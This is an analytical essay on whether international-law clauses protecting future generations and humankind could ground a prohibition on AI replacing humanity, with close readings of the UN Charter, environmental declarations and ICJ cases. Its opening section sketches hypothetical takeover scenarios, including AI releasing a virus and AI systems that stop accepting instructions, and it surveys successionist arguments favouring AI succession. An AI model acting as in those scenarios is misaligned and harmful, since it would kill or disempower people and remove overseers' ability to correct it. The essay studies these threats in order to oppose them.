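# Future-generations and humankind clauses in international law as precedents against AI replacing humanity

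## What the argument must prove

Since the Second World War, states have written concern for future generations, or for humankind as a whole, into many treaties and declarations. The United Nations Charter of 1945 opens with a resolve to save "succeeding generations" from war, and the preamble of the 1946 whaling convention describes whale stocks as a resource to safeguard "for future generations". The drafters of such clauses had war, whaling and, later, the climate in mind. Some people now fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace humanity. Does any existing text on future generations or humankind forbid that, or help to build a rule that would?

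### Four forms of replacement

Anyone who argues that these clauses are precedents for a rule against AI replacing humanity must first state what that rule would forbid. Replacement could happen in four quite different ways.

*Extermination* means that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. For example, an AI system that runs a laboratory designs and releases a virus, for reasons its owners never work out. Two years later, only a few hundred people are alive, and machines keep the power stations running.

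*Loss of control* means that people survive, but AI decides what happens instead of them. For example, several governments might put AI systems in charge of their armies, banks and power grids, and then discover that the systems no longer accept new instructions. Everyone would have food and housing, and elections would still take place, but their results would change nothing.

*Gradual displacement* means that human numbers or influence dwindle without any single unlawful act. For example, firms use AI systems instead of hiring people, ministries follow AI advice because it is usually right, and couples have fewer children each decade. After two centuries, a small human population has no part in the economy or government, and no court could identify a specific breach of the law.

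*Chosen succession* means that people knowingly hand the future to AI as their successor. After a long public debate, voters in one country after another transfer all public power to AI systems they consider wiser and better than themselves. Few people have children afterwards, and the last of them die in comfort.

These differences affect the legal argument. Extermination has victims and a cause of death. Loss of control need not kill anyone, so the complaint has to be about self-government. Gradual displacement involves no wrongful act to bring before a court, only a long failure to act. In chosen succession, the living have agreed to be replaced. A clause on future generations looks useful there because it concerns people who had no vote, but most of those people will never exist if the succession goes ahead.

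### Who would oppose a prohibition

Some people regard succession by AI as acceptable or good, so a prohibition would have opponents. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), defines these "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. Samuel's article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor". When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there for AI as a tool that lets people flourish, the organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment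 and destruction, but whose position leaves room for digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, gave a more formal argument in four steps in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence. Fourth, over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable.

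Even if succession will happen, that does not make it good. Sutton argues separately that it is good, as a great transition in the universe from beings that copy themselves to beings that somebody designs. The first step in the argument that succession will happen is the claim that governments do not agree. That step matters most to a treaty lawyer, because a treaty is a way of getting governments to agree on one point. Sutton also wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Extermination fails that condition, and so does loss of control unless people chose it. Sutton and a supporter of prohibition therefore disagree mostly about succession that people choose.

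Another argument, which *Eigenism* (2026) describes and rejects, comes from utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Human lives are fragile and take many resources to sustain, and the same resources could support many more contented digital minds. The paper imagines a hundred trillion of them, all barely happy. That is 12,500 for each of the roughly eight billion people alive, so their total happiness would be greater if each had more than 1/12,500 of a person's happiness. On this reasoning, a law that preserved humanity in place of the digital minds would make the world worse. *Eigenism* replies that individuals count for most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, and that a sprawling AI population would damage the social fabric.

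It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. A Wall Street Journal essay, summarised by Slashdot in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes untroubled acceptance of AI pushing humanity aside as a niche position with influential believers, including Google co-founder Larry Page. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. However, Musk did not say in the post that people should disappear.

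A milder position has more support. Under "handover", humanity survives and entrusts its direction to a benevolent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a fully aligned AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's estimate, made three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has rejected handover, but Williams doubts the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts the denial but argues that most AI companies have no better plan. Handover ends in loss of control, but humans consent to it, as they would in a chosen succession, so a prohibition that covered only accidents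 would miss it.

### Where international law comes from

No world parliament can pass a statute against AI replacing humanity, so lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. It tells the court's judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Judges also use earlier judgments and the writings of scholars to help them find the rules.

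A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention of 1969, which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), sets the rules for treaties. A treaty in force binds its parties (Article 26) but creates no obligations for a state that has not consented (Article 34). Even a perfect clause against replacement would therefore not bind a state that stayed out of the treaty, including one with a leading AI industry. A treaty's duties are in its numbered articles, or *operative clauses*. Its opening part, the *preamble*, states reasons and aims but imposes no duties by itself. This weakens the argument from future generations. *Future Generations Institutions to Implement International Obligations towards Future Generations* (2021), a book chapter that surveys references to future generations,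 finds them in surprisingly many international documents but seldom in the main body of binding treaties.

*Customary law* consists of unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. These rules can bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out the test in an annex. The practice must be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. States must also follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*). Each element needs its own evidence. Only states, and in certain cases international organisations, contribute practice, so a national law against building a successor to humanity would count but an AI company's promise never to build one would not. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming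 is not bound by it.

*General principles of law* come from national legal systems. *General Principles of Law*, a Peace Palace Library research guide, explains that courts turn to them where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter. AI replacement may well be such a matter, but an advocate would still have to find the principle in national law. National constitutions are the natural place to look, since the 2021 chapter finds that future-generations language has had its main influence there.

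*Soft law* means declarations and resolutions that are not binding but can influence binding law. Under the General Assembly text, a resolution cannot by itself create a customary rule, but it may be evidence of one or contribute to its development.

*Peremptory norms* (*jus cogens*) rank above the ordinary rules of international law, and no state may depart from them, even by treaty. The *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set two conditions for such a norm. The rule must already belong to general international law, and a very large and representative majority of states must accept that no departure from it is allowed. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and a state cannot exempt itself from the norm by persistently objecting. Each peremptory norm also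 creates an *obligation owed to all* (*erga omnes*), so any state may invoke a breach. The Commission's annex lists eight norms: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. Human survival is not on the list. It could still qualify because the list is open, but an advocate would have to prove from the beginning that states accept it as a peremptory norm. If the advocate succeeded, a treaty in which governments agreed on chosen succession would be void.

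### How to read a treaty

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention sets the general rule that a treaty is interpreted in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Purpose can help choose between meanings the words can bear, but it cannot supply missing words. The context includes the preamble, so a court can use it to interpret an article without finding a duty in the preamble itself. The interpreter also takes into account later agreements between the parties about the meaning, later practice that shows such agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, the interpreter may then use negotiating records to confirm a meaning or to settle one that remains ambiguous, obscure or absurd. Courts treat these rules as customary law and so apply them to treaties older than the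 Convention.

A treaty's wording takes precedence over its negotiating history, so opponents cannot rule out AI merely by objecting that no delegate in 1945 had it in mind. A ban on "any act" that poisons a river covers chemicals invented after the states signed, while a ban on dumping mercury does not, however much the parties cared about the river. Anyone relying on a clause must therefore determine whether its wording is general or specific.

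Supporters of a prohibition could also seek an agreement among the parties to an existing treaty that one of its clauses extends to AI. Anyone interpreting the treaty later would have to take that agreement into account. But an agreement that went far beyond the treaty's wording would begin to look like an amendment.

### Four kinds of support

A clause can help the case against replacement in four ways, and an advocate can easily claim one while proving another.

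If a future-generations or humankind clause is cited as a rule that already forbids AI from replacing humanity, it must be operative, in force and binding on the state concerned, and its words must cover the conduct.

A future-generations or humankind clause may guide the interpretation of another rule, but only if that rule is binding and its meaning is open. For example, if a treaty article obliges states to protect life and the parties dispute whether it covers a danger thirty years away, a commitment to future generations in the preamble supports the reading that it does.

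A future-generations or humankind clause may be evidence of emerging customary law. Treaty provisions and votes on resolutions can show what states accept as law, but the same wording in many treaties does not necessarily reflect a customary rule. The advocate must also show that states actually restrain AI, and that they do so because they think the law obliges them to.

A precedent may also serve as a model for a new treaty. A model needs no legal force, so a declaration is enough. It can shorten negotiations because governments have already found its wording acceptable, though it cannot win a court case.

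### Five questions for any clause

To find out which kind of support a clause gives, and against which form of replacement, a reader can put five questions to it.

1. Whom does it protect?
2. What does it protect: their existence, or the conditions and resources they will need?
3. What conduct does it require?
4. Who owes the duty?
5. What follows from a breach?

The first question is harder than it seems because "mankind" and "future generations" may cover different people, and somebody may argue that "generations" could include AI. Legal status alone does not settle that, because most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, as Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?*, but none has to. There is also a dispute about altered humans. Torres points out that many who expect "posthumans" to replace the biological species reject AI successors and want transformed versions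 of people instead.

The second question probably decides most cases. A duty to leave clean rivers to later generations can mean "if there are later generations, leave them clean rivers". On that reading, a state meets its duty even if there are no later generations, because nobody is deprived. A supporter of the precedent can answer that a state can't fulfill a duty to hand something on if there is nobody to receive it. That answer is fairly good where the verb is "transmit" and weaker where it is "conserve".

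A clause may require states to refrain from an act, to guarantee a result, to make proper efforts to prevent a harm (*due diligence*), or merely to take something into account. The duty normally falls on states, but companies build most advanced AI, so the advocate has to show that a state must control what its companies do. A breach also matters little if nobody can bring a complaint about it, and finding someone who can is especially hard when the victims are not yet born.

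### The method on an invented clause

Suppose ten states are bound by a treaty with this article: "Each Party shall protect the groundwater beneath its territory for the benefit of present and future generations." One state lets a company build data centres, and the AI systems running there later take over its government. Do the other nine states have a case under the treaty?

The clause protects present and future generations, which in ordinary meaning are people, by securing a resource for them, groundwater. Each state must protect that water within its own territory, and since the article contains no remedy, the general rules on state responsibility apply to a breach. If the data centres drained the aquifer, the nine have a good complaint about the aquifer but none about the lost government. Their best reply is that "for the benefit of future generations" presupposes people who are able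 to benefit. Under Article 31 that purpose can support a strict reading of "protect", but it cannot extend the duty from groundwater to self-government.

The article does not forbid replacing humanity with AI. It might guide the interpretation of another duty between the same ten states, and it is slight evidence that states accept legal duties towards later generations. It is a better model than it looks, because it is an operative provision that begins "Each Party shall".

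A clause could instead protect existence: "Each Party shall ensure the continued existence of humankind." Extermination would clearly breach it if it resulted from something a party did or allowed, and "ensure" suggests a guarantee rather than just proper efforts. Gradual displacement would be covered only when the human population fell towards zero, and a loss of influence alone would never be covered. Chosen succession would be a breach if people died out, even if voters had wanted it, because the clause does not make the duty depend on their consent. But if people lived on under AI rule, by choice or by accident, no party would be in breach, because humankind would still exist.

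## Weighing a preamble: the UN Charter and succeeding generations

Nearly every state is a party to the Charter of the United Nations, so it is the obvious real text to try first. An advocate would have difficulty relying on its promise to "save succeeding generations from the scourge of war" because the promise is in the preamble and concerns war.

### How the drafters arrived at the promise

The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, the great powers' 1944 draft of the Charter, had no preamble. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, several delegations asked for one at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and the committee responsible worked from a South African text. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, wrote that text. He had also attended the Paris peace conference 26 years earlier, and Cot and Pellet (1986), in *What they had in mind*, trace the preamble's first line to his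 experience of seeing a world war return. Smuts had written of "fratricidal" warfare, but the conference preferred "the scourge of war", probably because the allies were still fighting.

Smuts's draft began with "The High Contracting Parties", the usual phrase for states concluding a treaty. The American delegation wanted "We the peoples", modelled on the United States constitution. *The Drafting of the Human Rights Provisions of the UN Charter* (1997) credits the delegate Virginia Gildersleeve with the phrase, while Cot and Pellet think it was probably Sol Bloom's. The Dutch delegate objected that in the Netherlands the Crown makes treaties, not the people. As a compromise, the drafters had the peoples declare the aims and added a last sentence in which "our respective Governments" agree to the Charter and so take on its obligations.

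The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. They had seen two world wars but had no particular reason to think about human extinction. The preambles of later treaties on nuclear weapons come closer to addressing it.

### The promise under the five questions

The preamble promises to protect "succeeding generations" from war. The ordinary meaning of that phrase is the human descendants of those who lived through the two wars. The preamble also states general intentions, such as living together in peace and uniting strength, but governments' duty not to use force against other states is in Article 2. A breach of the preamble alone has no legal consequences.

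Saving succeeding generations from war covers very little of what replacement could involve. If AI-run armies killed everyone in a war between states, that would be the kind of disaster the drafters wanted to prevent, but if an AI system released a virus from a laboratory for its own reasons, there would be no war in the ordinary sense. The reply that later generations must exist to benefit works better here than it did for the invented groundwater clause, because the object of "save" is people rather than a resource. However, the sentence still specifies war as the thing governments are to save them from.

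Loss of control, gradual displacement and chosen succession can all happen peacefully. An AI government that ended war would keep the preamble's promise to save succeeding generations from it. An advocate arguing against these outcomes would do better to cite the preamble's lines on the "dignity and worth of the human person" and on better standards of life "in larger freedom". However, those lines do not mention future generations, and they too are statements of aims.

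### South West Africa

The best-known judicial remark on the Charter's preamble comes from a case about apartheid. South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony until the First World War. The League of Nations entrusted it to South Africa under a mandate that required South Africa to "promote to the utmost the material and moral well-being" of the inhabitants. South Africa instead extended its racial policies to the territory, and in 1949 it stopped sending the required annual reports.

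Under the mandate, any member of the League could take a dispute about it to court. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members, did so on 4 November 1960. *The South West Africa Cases*, a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, reports that the International Court of Justice decided in 1962 that it could hear the case, but in July 1966, after long argument about apartheid itself, dismissed the claims because the two applicants had no legal right or interest in the matter. The judges had split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

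The preamble came up because neither Ethiopia nor Liberia had suffered any injury of its own. One humanitarian argument in their favour was that the League's Covenant had called the well-being of such peoples a "sacred trust of civilisation", so every civilised nation might have a right to see the trust performed. In paragraph 50 of the judgment, the Court answered that humanitarian considerations may inspire rules of law but are not themselves such rules. It compared them to the preamble of the Charter, which forms the "moral and political basis" for the specific legal provisions that follow. The Court accepted that all states might care about the inhabitants, but held that this did not entitle them to sue.

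A state that sued over the replacement of humanity might well be in Ethiopia's position in the South West Africa cases, with a complaint on behalf of humankind and no separate injury of its own. If it relied only on the first line of the Charter, the other side would cite paragraph 50 of the 1966 judgment, which treats the preamble as a moral and political basis for the Charter's legal provisions and says such considerations are not in themselves rules of law.

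That paragraph is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the Court used the preamble only as a comparison and did not need to settle its status to decide the case. The Court has also since taken a broader view of who may sue. There is also good evidence from 1945 that the preamble was meant to have legal force. The rapporteur of the drafting committee reported that the Charter's provisions were all "equally valid and operative", and saw no grounds for giving the preamble less legal validity than the chapters on purposes and principles. Cot and Pellet explain this as part of a bargain in which respect for international law went into the preamble instead of the articles, and in exchange the rapporteur declared that the preamble had legal value too.

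Even so, an advocate cannot draw a rule from the rapporteur's report. The same committee distinguished between the preamble, which declares common intentions, and the principles, which set standards of conduct. A statement of intention can be a valid part of a treaty without telling anyone what to do. The words "determined to save" do not settle whether a minister should license a new AI system. On this reading, the 1945 report and the 1966 judgment are compatible, and neither makes the preamble a prohibition.

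### What a preamble can do

Preambles are more than decoration. In *Preambles in treaty interpretation*, Hulme describes how even experienced politicians are confused about their legal effect. When the US Senate considered New START, an arms treaty with Russia, some senators feared that a line in the preamble would oblige the United States to cut its missile defences. John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the preamble was obviously not binding, and others treated preambles as mainly diplomatic. Hulme finds that neither extreme fits the Vienna Convention.

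The International Labour Organization (ILO), which has adopted labour conventions for over a century, relies on Article 31(2) of the Convention, under which a treaty's preamble counts as part of its context. The ILO's Legal Adviser has consistently called preambles non-binding, but the ILO's *Binding force and interpretative value* calls their value for interpretation "beyond question".

The whaling convention of 1946 is a test of how much that value amounts to when a preamble mentions future generations. The parties recognise in its preamble an interest in "safeguarding for future generations the great natural resources represented by the whale stocks". They later agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling. However, Article VIII lets a government authorise its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this article for a Southern Ocean programme with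 annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Australia sued Japan over the programme in 2010.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia argued before the International Court of Justice that the whaling convention exists to conserve whales, so Article VIII, which allows people to kill them, is an exception that judges should read narrowly. Japan stressed sustainable exploitation and the freedom to hunt whales under customary law. The Court quoted the preamble's line about future generations, but it also quoted the lines saying that larger stocks would permit larger catches and that proper conservation would "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". It concluded that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of Article VIII was justified.

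Japan still lost *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). According to the International Court of Justice's summary, the judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. They found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with non-lethal methods, although the target for minke whales was about double that of the previous programme. The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits. Australia therefore won because of the words "for purposes of" in an article, and the future-generations line contributed little.

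Judge Cançado Trindade (2014) gave that line more weight. In his separate opinion in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, he began his discussion of the convention's purpose with the preamble. He also argued that the purpose could not be limited to developing the whaling industry, because many parties do not hunt whales and the parties had adopted a moratorium. His opinion may persuade later judges but does not bind them, and the majority had already accepted conservation as one of two aims.

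The majority's method should worry anyone who relies on a preamble to argue against AI replacing humanity. States rarely put only one aim into a preamble. If the preamble to an AI treaty mentions both human survival and the benefits of innovation, a court can balance the two and reach the same result it would have reached without the preamble. The whaling preamble also protects a resource, so on a narrow reading, human extinction would not violate it if whale stocks recovered.

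A preamble can also serve as a model for later texts, and the Charter's has a better record in that role. Cot and Pellet point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 repeats the preamble's lines on human rights and social progress, and that the two human rights covenants of 1966 refer to them. Words from the preamble therefore helped to produce enforceable articles that bind the covenants' parties, though the covenants came into force only in 1976, 31 years after the Charter.

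### The Security Council route

The Charter offers one way to bind states that would refuse to join a new treaty. Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace". If it finds one, it can impose measures under Chapter VII, and Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions.

The UN Security Council usually adopts binding rules for a particular country or conflict. In 2004, out of fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, it imposed general duties on all states in *Resolution 1540*. According to a briefing paper by Chatham House, a London research institute, the Council could adopt these rules under Chapter VII once it had stated that the spread of such weapons was a threat to international peace and security.

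UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce laws that prohibit these actors from making or possessing such weapons, and must control the relevant materials. A committee receives their reports. The resolution met opposition, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will notes in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, and the Council held an open debate before the vote. India, among others, objected to the Council acting as a legislature. All 15 Council members voted in favour.

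A member of the Council could now propose this sentence: "All States shall adopt and enforce laws which prohibit any person or company from developing an AI system that nobody can reliably shut down." The form suits the subject because AI companies are non-state actors. What else would the proposal need?

The Council would have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. That article is binding, but the Charter does not define "threat to the peace", so the preamble can help to interpret it. The reference to succeeding generations supports the view that a threat may take decades to arrive. An advocate may not even need the preamble, because the Council has already recognized a threat that was not military. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

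The resolution would also need binding language. Resolution 1540 was adopted under Chapter VII, and its main paragraphs begin with "Decides". When the Council only "calls upon" states to act, it is usually making a request. Governments also have no agreed test for whether somebody can "reliably" shut down an AI system, whereas existing treaties already dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Without such a test, each state could pass a law that its own companies already satisfied.

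Finally, at least nine of the Security Council's 15 members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against. A no vote from any of the five is a veto, even if the other 14 members vote in favour, but an abstention is not. If all five vote in favour, they need the votes of only four of the ten elected members.

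The comparison with 2004 is weakest here. Resolution 1540 required little of the permanent members, because it left their own nuclear arsenals alone and kept such weapons away from other people. A resolution on advanced AI would restrict companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto it. If they ever agreed to one, though, the veto would then protect the rule, because a resolution with no end date remains in force until the Council ends it, and a single permanent member can prevent that.

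If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under its resolution 377 of 1950. During the debate on that resolution, the American delegate, John Foster Dulles, relied partly on the preamble to argue that the United Nations rested on the will of peoples to unite their strength for peace, not on unanimity among the great powers. But the Assembly can only recommend collective measures, so on AI it would produce soft law.

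The Security Council could act most easily against extermination, since a danger to people in every country is hard to describe as any one state's internal affair. Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of this danger. If an AI system made a biological weapon in a private laboratory, a state would be in breach if it had no law against such work or had not required the laboratory to secure its materials, but not if it had good laws and proper controls that the AI system evaded.

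The Security Council could act on a loss of control over AI if it affected armed forces or spread across borders. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, which targets non-state actors, would not be enough, because governments might themselves hand control of their armies to AI. The Council would have to restrict state programmes as well as private ones, including those of its permanent members.

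Gradual displacement is hard to see as a "threat to the peace". The Security Council has wide discretion, but it would have to apply the phrase to automated offices and falling birth rates, with no violence or particular event to respond to.

If people chose to be succeeded by AI, the Security Council's response would depend on which countries had made that choice. If one country handed its government and weapons to an AI system, alarmed neighbours might persuade the Council to act. That country could answer that its people had exercised their right of self-determination. The International Law Commission lists that right among the peremptory norms, and says a resolution is not binding to the extent that it conflicts with such a norm. It is unsettled whether self-determination includes a right to give up self-government permanently. If most countries had made the same choice, their governments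 would hold most of the votes on the Council.

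## Reading duties to future generations: Stockholm, Rio and the Climate Convention

The Charter mentions succeeding generations only in its preamble, in connection with war. From 1972 onwards, states also put future generations into numbered provisions, mostly about the environment. Lawyers have built a theory around these provisions that treats living people as trustees for those who come after them. If the theory is right, it seems to follow that living people may not hand everything to AI and let future generations disappear.

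### Four clauses and their rank

In 1972, states adopted a declaration of 26 principles at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm. Twenty years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, they adopted another declaration and opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Climate Convention) for signature. Four clauses in these texts are relevant here.

| Clause | Rank | Duty | Beneficiaries |
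|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Principle 1 (1972) | Soft law | Man bears "a solemn responsibility to protect and improve the environment" | "present and future generations" |
| Stockholm Principle 2 (1972) | Soft law | Natural resources "must be safeguarded" through planning or management | "present and future generations" |
| Rio Principle 3 (1992) | Soft law | The right to development "must be fulfilled" so as to meet developmental and environmental needs fairly | "present and future generations" |
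| Climate Convention, Article 3(1) (1992) | Operative clause of a treaty in force | The parties "should protect the climate system" on the basis of equity | "present and future generations of humankind" |

The declarations use the word "must", but they are soft law, and an advocate would rather have that word in a binding treaty. The Climate Convention is binding and has nearly every state as a party, but Article 3(1) provides only that the parties "should" protect the climate. The opening line of Article 3 is stronger, since it provides that the parties "shall be guided" by the principles listed there when they carry out the Convention. A government that set its climate policy without considering later generations would have trouble defending itself under that line, but one that considered them and still approved a coal plant would probably not breach Article 3(1), although it might breach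 other rules.

The four clauses also protect the environment, natural resources, the climate system and the needs that development should meet. None protects human existence or self-government. Stockholm Principle 1 comes closest, because it begins with a right to "freedom, equality and adequate conditions of life" and condemns "foreign domination". However, its responsibility towards later generations concerns only the environment, and "foreign domination" comes at the end of a list that includes apartheid and colonial oppression. Rio Principle 3 may even help an AI company, which can argue that its systems will meet developmental needs sooner than anything else would.

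The clauses fail as direct prohibitions, because if AI systems took over every government and cut emissions to zero, the climate would be safer than it is under human governments. A better argument starts from the words "for the benefit of", which appear in both Stockholm Principle 2 and Article 3(1) of the Climate Convention. Someone who has to look after a thing for another person's benefit is much like a trustee.

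### Brown Weiss's planetary trust

The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss developed this comparison in a 1984 article, *The Planetary Trust*, and a 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for another (the beneficiary). *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this applies to generations. The property is the Earth's natural resources and humanity's cultural heritage. Each generation is a beneficiary of earlier generations and a trustee for later ones, so it may use what it inherits but must also pass it on.

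Brown Weiss proposed three principles for judging whether a generation has done this. Under the principle of *options*, it must keep natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and follow their own values. A country that replaced all its wheat varieties with one would fail this test, even if the harvests were excellent. Under the principle of *quality*, a generation must leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it. Under the principle of *access*, its members must have fair access to what they inherited and must preserve that access for later generations.

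AI could replace people without lowering the quality of the planet, and might well raise it. The principle of options is more promising. Basson and colleagues explain that Brown Weiss's criteria should leave later generations the flexibility to "self-determine their own identified goals". If people hand every public decision to systems that nobody can switch off, their grandchildren will have little power to set their own goals. But Brown Weiss wrote about natural and cultural resources, so an advocate would have to count self-government as part of the cultural inheritance. This is arguable, since people do inherit parliaments and constitutions, but it is a stretch.

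Paul Barresi objected that the theory would fit Western legal traditions only if it focused on individual rights and on fairness among people alive at the same time. Brown Weiss answered in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* that the principle's development during the 1990s suggests it "already strikes a deep chord" in the world's major legal traditions. Scholars' writings are only an aid to judges, so an advocate needs a court that has adopted the trust.

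### What the Court accepted in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the General Assembly on states' duties regarding climate change. An advisory opinion is authoritative but does not bind states. Paragraphs 155 to 157 of the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) deal with *intergenerational equity*, the principle that each generation must treat later ones fairly in what it uses up and passes on.

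Many participants in the case had invoked intergenerational equity, though they understood it in different ways. In paragraph 155 the Court called the principle's relevance to climate duties "undisputable" and quoted Article 3(1) of the Climate Convention. In paragraph 156 it came close to Brown Weiss's view, saying that the principle expresses the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", who must preserve "dignified living conditions" and pass them on to future generations.

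Paragraph 157 then limits the role of intergenerational equity. The Court treated it as one form of equity in general, which operates *infra legem* (within the law) and guides the interpretation of rules that already apply, "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law". In paragraph 161, the Court listed it among several guiding principles, including sustainable development and precaution. The listing has some significance, because the Court refused to treat another well-known principle, "polluter pays", as part of the applicable law.

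The Court had explained in an earlier case that when a rule allows several interpretations, a court may use equity of this kind to choose the one closest to the requirements of justice. Suppose that a treaty obliged each party to keep the automated systems in its armed forces "under adequate human control". One state's officers can control its systems today, but it has closed the schools that taught them how, and in thirty years nobody will know. Intergenerational equity supports finding that control inadequate, because "adequate" can refer to the future as well as the present. But if the same state handed its banks and courts to AI, intergenerational equity would not help, because the treaty covers only armed forces.

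In *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, Lalonde (2026) welcomes the opinion as a whole but finds its treatment of intergenerational equity essentially symbolic. Lalonde, who co-led the drafting of a petition that brought testimony to the Court, argues that the judges could have drawn on forty years of scholarship, including Brown Weiss's list of concrete duties, but did not. They usually wrote of "present and future generations" together, without saying what states owe to future generations in particular, and they never recognised future people as holders of rights. Lalonde also objects that a state's failure can still reach a court only after at least some of the harm has happened. This is a serious defect for anyone worried about extermination, because nobody would be left to bring the case.

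Waswa, in *Future Generations Have 'Interests': the ICJ Holds*, reads the opinion more generously, arguing that it goes beyond guidance and makes the interests of future generations justiciable, meaning that a court can rule on them. The dispute is over one sentence in paragraph 157, which calls for "due regard for the interests of future generations" when states decide on policies. Before the Court ruled, Caroline Foster had asked whether international law contains an unrecognised duty of this kind, as the University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations* reports. Lalonde's reading is closer to the text on this point, because the Court attached due regard to policies by which states fulfil "their obligations under the relevant treaties and customary international law". A judge may therefore ask whether a government considered later generations when it carried out a duty, but the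 duty itself must come from a treaty or customary law.

### May a trustee abolish the beneficiary?

The best argument from these materials against replacement is that present generations hold the conditions of human life in trust for later ones. A trustee must act for the beneficiaries and may not give the property to a stranger. A trustee who ends the line of beneficiaries makes the trust impossible to carry out. On this argument, states may not replace later human generations with AI, or allow companies to do so, because those generations are the beneficiaries.

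Some of the Court's wording supports this, above all the verb "transmitting", which implies a recipient. The word "dignified" may extend the argument to loss of control, since people may live comfortably but without dignity if machines feed and house them and no official has to listen to them. The trust is especially useful against chosen succession. If every living voter agreed to hand the future to AI, most legal complaints would fail, but trustees cannot release themselves from a trust by unanimous vote.

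The limits in paragraph 157 still apply to this argument. The Court mentioned trustees to explain the idea behind a guiding principle, and did not apply the law of trusts to states. A court could use the argument to interpret a duty a state already has, such as a duty to protect life, but could not find a state in breach of international law solely for "abolishing the beneficiary".

### The conditional reading

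The trust itself also poses a difficulty, because it can protect property for future people without obliging anyone to bring them into existence. Suppose a woman leaves a house in trust for her future grandchildren and makes her son and daughter the trustees. They must keep the roof in good repair and may not sell the house to pay for holidays. If neither has a child, the trust fails and the house goes to a cousin. The son and daughter have still broken no duty, because they only had to keep the house sound for any grandchildren there might be.

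A court can read the environmental clauses as duties that apply only if there are later people, because only people who exist have "needs" (Rio Principle 3) or receive a "benefit" (Article 3(1) of the Climate Convention). This reading leaves open whether there should be later people.

The conditional reading is sensible because if the trust required beneficiaries to exist, any government with a falling birth rate might be in breach. Its obvious remedy would be to press people into having children, but the UN convention on discrimination against women protects the right to decide freely on the number and spacing of one's children. Most people who want a prohibition on AI replacing humanity would not want it to have that effect.

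Supporters of the trust argument can answer from contract law. Under the German civil code, if a party in bad faith prevents a condition from being met, the law treats the condition as met, and other legal systems have similar rules. If this is a general principle of law, a state that helped to wipe out later generations could not plead that there were none to protect. In the example of the house, a trustee who poisoned the grandchildren could hardly claim that the trust had lapsed because there were no grandchildren. But this answer requires bad faith or some other wrong, so it applies to extermination but not to couples deciding not to have children, which is not a wrong.

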